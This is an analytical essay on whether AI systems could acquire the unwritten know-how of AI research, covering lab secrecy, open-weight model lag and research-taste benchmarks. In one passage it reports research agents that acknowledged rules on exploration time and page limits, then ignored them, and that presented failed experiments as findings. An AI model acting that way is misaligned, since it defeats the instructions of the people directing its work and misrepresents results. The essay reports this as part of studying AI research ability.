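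An American experiment in the 1960s tested the design work separately. As Nautilus describes, the laboratory at Livermore picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, which they did. This suggests that outsiders can recover the design knowledge, but they never had to build anything, and much of the practical skill lies in building.

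Livermore's own early history suggests the opposite. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when the United States set up the laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed. Neither secrecy nor a shortage of material explains these failures, so they are a cleaner test than the Soviet case. However, the designers were trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so they might have failed even with experienced colleagues.

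Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes it slower and more expensive, with more failures at the start. He adds that know-how is often built into equipment. In the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine instead. Know-how spreads in the same way through open AI models and software libraries.

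### AI labs publish less than they used to

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the computing power used for training. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out all of these, along with the hardware and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Google DeepMind has also become more guarded about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. A rival may find the same method in that time.

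The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers revised the criteria between the two editions, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much disclosure declined. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

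Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep secrets too. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases. None came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. A downloaded model reflects its developer's choices about data, but a researcher can't easily infer those choices from its parameters.

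### How the know-how gets out

Know-how spreads most directly when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and started the company in 2021. By December of that year they had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters. They had done similar work before, so they did not have to rediscover the methods.

Companies pay a great deal for experienced researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. Offers anywhere near that size suggest that these researchers know things a company cannot get from papers. They do not show how much of that knowledge is specific secrets and how much is judgement, and a company may also pay to keep a good researcher away from a competitor.

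Employers sometimes go to court when departing staff take confidential files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking such files before moving to OpenAI. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over files about Google's AI supercomputers. These cases concern documents, which can reveal a recipe or a hardware design, but the Soviet experience with Fuchs's description suggests that the recipient still has a lot to work out.

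Some know-how spreads because developers publish it. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of open-weight models have released detailed technical reports that cover more than the final settings. The report on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, described two approaches the team had tried without success. Such reports and public training playbooks give newcomers some of what the laser builders could get only by visiting.

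A lagging laboratory can also learn from a rival's model without help from the rival's staff. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

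Distillation transfers skill without much of the know-how behind it. Training on a rival's answers may help a model write better code, but it doesn't show the developer how the rival chose its training data or kept its chips running. A developer that relied on distillation alone could stay close behind the leader for years without learning how to overtake it.

Some advantages are also hard for followers to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs could pull ahead in one technical area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. A follower with few users would have little such feedback, even if it knew exactly how the method worked.

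### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are useful for measuring how fast followers catch up, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he calculated the lag at release, which is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the developer released the open model's weights.

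| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, hence the figure of about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, while the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. The 93 days measure how long ago closed models reached 337, not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

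The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cybersecurity ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and in cybersecurity to one from four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

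These figures may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not available online. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions can end up in its training data. If this also affects the newer estimates, the real lag is probably longer than three months.

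Even so, followers seem to catch up faster than they did in 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released it to developers. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched its score that December, with 94.1 against 95.5. The leading labs were disclosing less about their methods during this time, but their secrecy has not kept rivals more than a few months behind.

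### A quick newcomer and a slow giant

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a newcomer that caught up quickly. Founded in 2023, it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka places the model 130 days behind the closed models, which is exactly how long before R1 OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had not published its training method, and it hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users, which made the model harder to copy.

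But the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1 leave out the earlier work that helped DeepSeek learn how to train reasoning models. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already had its own AI researchers and thousands of chips. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, it published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1.

Amazon had much more money and did worse by this measure. When it released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, the model was 175 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out almost a month earlier with a higher score. Money and chips are evidently not enough to reach the front quickly. This doesn't show that Amazon lacked know-how, since it may have started late or had different priorities. The delay was also much shorter than the 20 years that the sapphire measurements took.

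Another recent case helps to separate know-how from copying. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. In September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks.

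Z.ai probably could not have collected many answers from Mythos Preview, because few people could use it, though Z.ai may have trained on the outputs of other closed models. Still, within about four months it had given an existing base model an ability that Anthropic had considered dangerous enough to restrict. This suggests that at least some post-training know-how spreads quickly or is not very hard to rediscover. GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview in everything, and Barry's broader index places it further behind.

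### Would an AI system have the same advantages?

The followers' lag of three to seven months is a poor measure of how long an AI system would need to acquire the know-how, and it can mislead in both directions. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. But Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips because of American export controls, so some of their lag may come from a lack of computing power, and the part due to know-how would then be shorter.

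Followers also have help that an AI system may not have, most importantly experienced people. DeepSeek's researchers could read about someone else's training run and recognise which details mattered, because they had trained models themselves. Similarly, the number of visits Collins's laser builders needed depended partly on what they already knew. An AI model that has only read papers lacks this experience. If it works inside a frontier lab, it can ask experienced colleagues, but the work then still depends on them.

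Dennis writes that the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and they have to repeat the process for each new designer. AI has one advantage over people here, because a lab that has trained one model to do a research task well can run as many copies as its chips allow.

A lab could help its models catch up on a skill by training them on a stronger model's answers, whether humans or AI systems led its research. The leading lab has no stronger model to copy, so a short lag among followers is weak evidence of how fast the leader could move without its human researchers.

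Followers also know that the goal is reachable, which can save much wasted effort. The inventors of the TEA laser kept going although people had assured them that the principle could not possibly work, but later groups knew that it did. When o1-preview came out, every other lab learned that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, even though OpenAI had kept the method secret.

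An AI system would share this advantage only when trying to rediscover something another lab had already done. Like PaperRepro, it would have a rough target and could keep trying until it got there. When an experiment on a new idea fails, neither a person nor a model can determine for certain whether the idea is bad or whether something as small as the length of a wire is wrong.

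## How much of it do current AI systems lack?

By late 2026 the best AI models could beat experienced researchers at planning experiments, as long as the goal was to raise a known score. Models only slightly older did badly when they had to decide what would count as a good result. This evidence comes mainly from five tests of how well models do research. The tests are only indirect evidence about undocumented know-how, because a model that fails may lack the knowledge or may have it and use it poorly.

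### Planning experiments when the goal is fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste, how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results once they have a problem to work on. To separate this skill from coding, it splits the work between two roles. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is human.

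Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours. After every experiment, the Researcher saw a score on a validation set (data reserved for checking progress). The final result came from a separate test set that the Researcher never saw.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to select the 500 million that would best train a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, yet the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter out menus and spam, and which of these questions to investigate with the next hour of chip time.

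For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task. The baseline was the best of their attempts, while each model's result was its average over six attempts per task, so the comparison slightly favours the humans.

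The main measure is the compute multiplier. It takes the lower of the two final scores and compares how much chip time each side needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach that score ÷ model's chip time to reach that score

Whichever side has the lower final score counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model matched the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. OpenAI's o1 got 0.07, because the experts needed only about 7% of the 40 hours to match its final score. The multipliers for different tasks are combined using a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient on one task and half as efficient on another gets 1 overall. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with people directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with another model of similar strength and converted the result.

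| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 came first, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results often varied greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

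### Two readings of the trend

The measured rate of progress depends on which column of the table we use. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8, and its growth rate has not changed significantly.

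Both can be right, because scores usually rise quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 on the last 5%. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, while one that matches the expert's final score has a multiplier of 1, so a small improvement in the final score quadruples the multiplier. Something like this happened between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, when the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score rose by about 60%.

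The compute multiplier is the more useful figure for a lab limited by experiment compute, since it measures how far each hour of chip time goes. The final score is a better guide to whether models will find things that people would have missed. The fast trend also covers less than a year, though the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis without the two newest models, and with different choices of reference.

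### Is it only tuning?

A sceptic could object that these tasks only measure how well models can raise a score. Every task comes with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers at a frontier lab often have to work out what to measure before they can improve anything. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this objection, and say that the progress they measured has come mainly from tuning and from moderately difficult adaptations of known methods.

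They tested part of the objection on four of the tasks by removing the validation set and telling the models that a final score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts had been able to see their scores.

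Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data would be, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-back training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Newer models seem to be better at choosing a good measure. This only partly answers the sceptic, because someone had still chosen the problem and there was still a right answer.

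Jaffe and Sherburn also used Anthropic's Fable 5.0 to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and check whether they contained anything new. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed one of those parts. None included a part missing from the literature. They used the same method on the experts' submissions and found no new parts there either. Of those submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

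The experts did work differently from Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment. It also seldom dropped an idea partway through.

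Asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments is a more direct test of what they know. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with 1,173 experiments from their own runs. Each model saw the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, then predicted the next score. They measured each error relative to how much scores had typically been changing in that run.

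Guessing that the next score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. Models have closed about half of the gap between these errors, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030. No experts made the same predictions, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap a good researcher's know-how would close.

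### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers used Claude as a coding agent on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the investigation back. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

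Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

These figures overstate how well the models would do across all decisions, because Anthropic picked moments when the human was known to have gone wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview too, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong in over two thirds of all decisions. Anthropic doesn't say how common wrong turns were, but skilled researchers probably don't make them that often.

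The second set also helps with one worry about using Claude as the judge. If the judge simply preferred suggestions from other Claude models, they should have done well on both sets. But nobody tried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the researcher's choice with an imagined outcome for the model's. Any sensible suggestion would look better than a choice that had ended badly, and would look worse than one that had ended well, even if the suggestion might have worked just as well. The models' true results may therefore be lower than 64% on the first set and higher than 20% on the second.

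The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. The rise is still modest, though, and comes from 129 cases.

### Judging research proposals

Researchers have to decide whether a project is worth doing before they run any experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

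The study started with 93 proposals presented in an Anthropic research fellowship. Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

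At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after the discussion. They also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any one proposal could appear. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

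The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60%. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this is only just better than chance. None of the other models, including Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was distinguishable from chance.

Some of the failures had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also tended to pick the proposal that answered the original question more closely, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

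Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, the models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Spangher and colleagues had more success with examples, but they trained models on far more judgements than would fit in a prompt.

The main weakness of the test is that nobody carried out the proposals. The answer counted as right is just the project one confident researcher preferred, and we can't tell whether it would have taught us more than the other. Agreement was also low at the start. If experienced researchers disagree about most pairs, AI safety may have less shared taste for a model to learn than people assume.

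*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals and judged them against the research published in those areas in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method avoids relying on a few raters, but it rewards a model for predicting what a field will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

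### Doing a whole project

Unlike these tests, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could carry an open question through to a finished paper. Its "shadow evaluations" used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents tried to answer these questions without seeing the papers, and one author of each paper reviewed the result.

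One question was whether an AI model's personality can be broken into separate traits that can be controlled by changing the model's parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data.

The agents ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. The engineering went well. The agents fixed rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they needed people to solve was a bug in the agent software. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to where the reviewers had started. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

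Kirgis and colleagues read through the agents' logs and found five ways in which they had gone wrong:

- Poor judgement about what is publishable. The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings.
- Uncreative responses to problems. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- Failure to start again. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it wanted could exist.
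- Poor use of resources. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5.
- Drifting from instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers also went over the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the model or the agent software had caused the failures. Most of them recurred. One was reversed, as this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. It did better in one respect, finding a dataset with a real changeover to new data instead of making an artificial one. The team planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

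Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the work and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents' own AI reviewer gives the human reviews some support, since it rejected every draft and raised many of the same complaints. But it may reject any paper, and one of the outside AI tools had recommended accepting early drafts.

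There is no human comparison either. The original papers took months of work, and nobody asked an expert to write a paper on the same questions in six days. NeurIPS also rejects most of the papers people submit. The scores show that the agents fell well short of publishable research, but not how far they fell short of what a person could do in the same six days.

### Problems that delayed OpenAI

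OpenAI-Proof Q&A comes closest to testing the know-how of a frontier lab. OpenAI built it from 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. The model being tested gets code and records from the work and has to explain what went wrong, for example why a model's performance has dropped or why its training measurements look strange. Hugging Face had to do much the same with SmolLM3. In 2025, OpenAI's models solved fewer than one in ten of the problems.

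Outsiders can't learn much about small differences between models from a set of 20 private problems. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. The model may have lacked some fact about OpenAI's systems that the company's staff take for granted, or it may have had all the information it needed and failed to combine it.

OpenAI separately rates how much its models could contribute to AI self-improvement. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate group of evaluations for deciding whether a model reaches High.

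A model could be rated High under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework while still depending on other people's know-how. The threshold for High is helping researchers as much as if each had been given a very good mid-career research engineer in 2024. Fully automated research falls under the next level up, Critical. A model could reach High mainly by writing and debugging code, and it could rely on researchers to explain how things work, as a human engineer relies on colleagues.

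### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the tests used different models, and models improved quickly during 2026. But this can't explain everything, because some models took more than one test. Opus 4.8 finished about level with the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, yet the papers it wrote for the shadow evaluations were clear rejections, and it chose between proposals no better than chance. Opus 5 was ahead of the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks but also chose between proposals no better than chance.

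A bigger difference is whether the model can find out that it is wrong. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, a bad idea uses up some chip time and then gets a low score. The agents in the shadow evaluations got pages of written criticism and had to work out which parts mattered. Models do extremely well when feedback is clear. For example, Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

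Developers can more easily train models on tasks that a program can grade, so we expect those skills to improve first, but it is unclear whether they will carry over to other kinds of research. A LessWrong post about *TASTE* argues that if practice on one hard-to-check task carried over well to others, models would probably be much stronger already.

The tests also use different criteria for a right answer. Jaffe and Sherburn score the quality of the final result, regardless of whether an expert would have approved of the method. Baig and colleagues score agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. If models were near chance because they had better judgement, their answers shouldn't change so much when someone swaps the order of the proposals.

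### Missing know-how, or missing ability?

You could measure how much know-how a model lacks by giving it the same research problem with and without the unwritten knowledge. Tests of PaperRepro came fairly close to this for published papers. Removing each source of unstated detail made its results much worse. Nobody has published such a comparison for frontier research, so the evidence there is indirect.

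Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, who had worked at leading labs and presumably knew things that no paper contains. So on tasks of that size, whatever the experts knew that Opus 5.5 didn't helped them less than its other advantages helped it. But these were small experiments on a single chip, and the Coder handled the implementation for both sides. Neither side had to deal with loss spikes in a huge model, failing machines or full storage, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of know-how that the OPT and SmolLM3 teams needed most.

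Models also do better when given more time to think. Extra thinking time adds nothing to what a model learned in training, so any gain has to come from using that knowledge better or from looking things up. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a compute multiplier for Opus 5.0 of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. When they had it keep thinking while its experiments ran, it seemed to improve further, though the difference was within the margin of error. It began to write down predictions before seeing results and to decide in advance when it would stop a failing experiment. It also searched the literature more widely, so some of the gain may have come from reading. On the safety proposals, Fable 5 went from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum.

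Many textbooks contain good habits of this kind, as well as the advice to repeat a run before trusting a small improvement, which Fable 5.1 rarely followed. In these cases the models probably had the knowledge but didn't act on it. The same is probably true of the agents that broke the page limit or left their credits unspent, since their instructions covered both.

The poor judgement in the shadow evaluations is a better candidate for missing know-how. The agents' AI reviewers had already pointed out the hand-picked data and the overly broad conclusions, but listed them among many smaller complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. An experienced researcher would have seen which ones were fatal. People seem to learn this judgement by writing papers, having them rejected and talking to colleagues about why, which makes it a plausible example of what Collins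 calls collective tacit knowledge. More public text might not help much, because published reviews rarely show how much each complaint counted.

Anthropic's second set of moments is harder to interpret. The researchers' strong moves usually beat the models' suggestions, perhaps because the researchers knew things about Anthropic's systems that never came up in the session. But Anthropic chose those moments because the researchers' moves were strong, so we would expect the same result even if the researchers and the models knew the same things.

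OpenAI could separate the two explanations with the problems it already has. It could give a model each problem first with only the code and the run's records, then with staff notes on similar past failures added, leaving out any notes that gave away the answer. If the model solved many more problems with the notes, it had lacked know-how. If it solved about the same number, either the notes weren't useful or the model couldn't reason well enough to use them.

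## Can AI systems learn it from a lab's own records?

Amazon researchers made this kind of comparison with small models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. For each one, they recorded the starting setup, the change they made and how much it helped or hurt. They then asked AI models to predict the results of some of these experiments, with and without access to records of other experiments.

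One setup used a small version of the open model OLMo3, with 100 million parameters. Opus 5 had to rank 160 changes by how much they would help, and the researchers compared its ranking with the real one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It scored 0.62 without records and 0.90 after reading 320 of them. Extra thinking helped little without records, raising Opus 5's score from 0.61 at low effort to 0.65 at maximum effort. Wang and colleagues tested 13 AI models, and even the weakest with records (0.64) slightly outscored the strongest without them.

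So in this setup the models lacked information more than ability. But many of the past changes resembled the new ones, and a simple formula that averaged the results of the most similar past changes scored 0.78. The records were also unusually tidy, since each one linked a decision to a measured result, which much of what people write at a frontier lab probably doesn't do.

### What a lab writes down

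| Record | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and its change history | Working methods, exact settings, fixes | The symptom that led to a fix, options nobody coded |
| Experiment configurations and results | Which changes helped and which failed | Why someone thought the experiment worth running |
| Chat | Quick answers, hunches, warnings to newcomers | Whatever everyone in the channel already knows |
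| Design documents | Goals, options considered, stated reasons | Changes of plan after the document was finished |
| Incident reports | Symptoms, false leads, causes | Small faults and near misses that nobody reported |

These records cover relational know-how best, because people have to put it into words whenever a colleague asks. A lab needs more than one kind of record, though. For the SmolLM3 seed bug, the code history would contain the fix, but only an incident report would describe the symptoms.

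Lab records capture less of researchers' practised skill and taste. When an experienced researcher stops a run because its loss curve looks wrong, the log contains the curve and the time of the decision. A model could learn from thousands of such decisions even if the researcher never explained them, but it could not learn from reasons or conversations that nobody recorded. For example, if a senior researcher talks a colleague out of an idea over lunch, the lab has no record that anyone considered it.

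### Training on the records

Google has published an unusually detailed account of further training on internal data. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of the Gemini model for the company's own software engineers. Google built it roughly as follows.

1. They collected about a trillion tokens of six kinds: code, code changes and reviews, problems and their fixes, internal documentation, performance logs, and timelines of what engineers did.
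2. They turned many of these records into exercises. A code review supplies the original code, the reviewer's comment and the corrected code, so the model can practise producing the correction. Editing logs show when a program stopped building and when it built again, and whatever the engineer changed in between is the fix. This gave them millions of examples without anyone labelling them.
3. They tried different proportions of the data on smaller models.
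4. They took a copy of Gemini from before the end of its general training and continued training it on a mixture of internal data and some of the original data.
5. They post-trained the result on examples that included employees' past exchanges with internal AI tools, after people had checked them.

The fourth step was a response to an earlier failure. The team had first started from the fully trained Gemini, which forgot much of what it knew as it learned the new material. Its score on a data science test fell from 45.8% to 11.9%, and on competitive programming from 16.6% to 1.3%. Starting from an earlier copy and mixing in old data raised the scores to 39.0% and 12.0%. Progress also stalled almost halfway through training. The internal data was so uniform that the model sent too much of it to a few of its specialised parts, and some of it went unprocessed.

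In September 2025 Google compared the customised model with ordinary Gemini in a blind trial with 29,000 developers. The customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation, and about 17% more of its accepted code survived into developers' final submissions. This is good evidence that a model can learn a company's undocumented engineering practice. It is weaker evidence about research, because Kini and colleagues do not mention any records of AI experiments in the training data.

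Training a model on a small set of records can make its proposals worse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 300 past experiments to try to get a 27-billion-parameter model to propose better ones. Before training, its proposals for ordinary language models made them worse on average, with a gain of −7.9 (in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text). The gain fell to −12.2 after training on the 300 proposals and to −23.0 after training on only the successful ones. Putting the same 300 records in the prompt raised the gain to +4.0.

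Lin and colleagues did much better when they used the records to judge ideas. GPT-6 Sol read 100 records and predicted how well each new proposal would do, and the smaller model used those predictions as feedback in training. With another 100 real experiments during training, the smaller model reached +17.1, compared with +6.2 for GPT-6 Sol with all 300 records in its prompt. A few hundred past proposals seem to be enough for a model to judge new ones usefully, though too few for it to learn to write good ones by imitation.

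### Searching the records while the model works

A lab can also leave the model unchanged and let it search the lab's records. The agent writes a query based on its task, retrieves the records that seem to match best, discards the irrelevant ones, and either searches again or starts work.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system of this kind for published papers, built to help a model judge which of two research ideas would work better. The system fetched 15 papers per query and summarised each in relation to the question. On 600 test questions, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without search and 53.0% with it. But when the system relied on the papers' abstracts, accuracy fell to 38.8%, lower than without search. A lab that indexed only the titles and conclusions of its experiments might have the same problem,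 since the important details are often in the middle of a log.

### Turning records into instructions

The third method condenses many records into a short guide that agents read before they start. A model goes through the records on one subject, say unstable training runs, and writes down the lessons that recur. The lab then tests each lesson by giving agents the same tasks with and without it, and keeps the lessons that help.

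PaperRepro wrote its notes on common practice in much this way. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used a program that automatically searches for better instructions for a model. The model had to choose which of several candidate solutions an agent should run, and one of the program's instructions was to tolerate small faults that the agent could easily fix. An experienced researcher might do this without thinking to mention it.

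A short guide sometimes leaves out the condition that made a lesson true. A guide based on the SmolLM3 trials might have warned against Muon without mentioning the seed bug. An agent that searched the full records would have had a chance to learn about the bug.

### Cost, freshness and leaks

| | Further training | Search | Written instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
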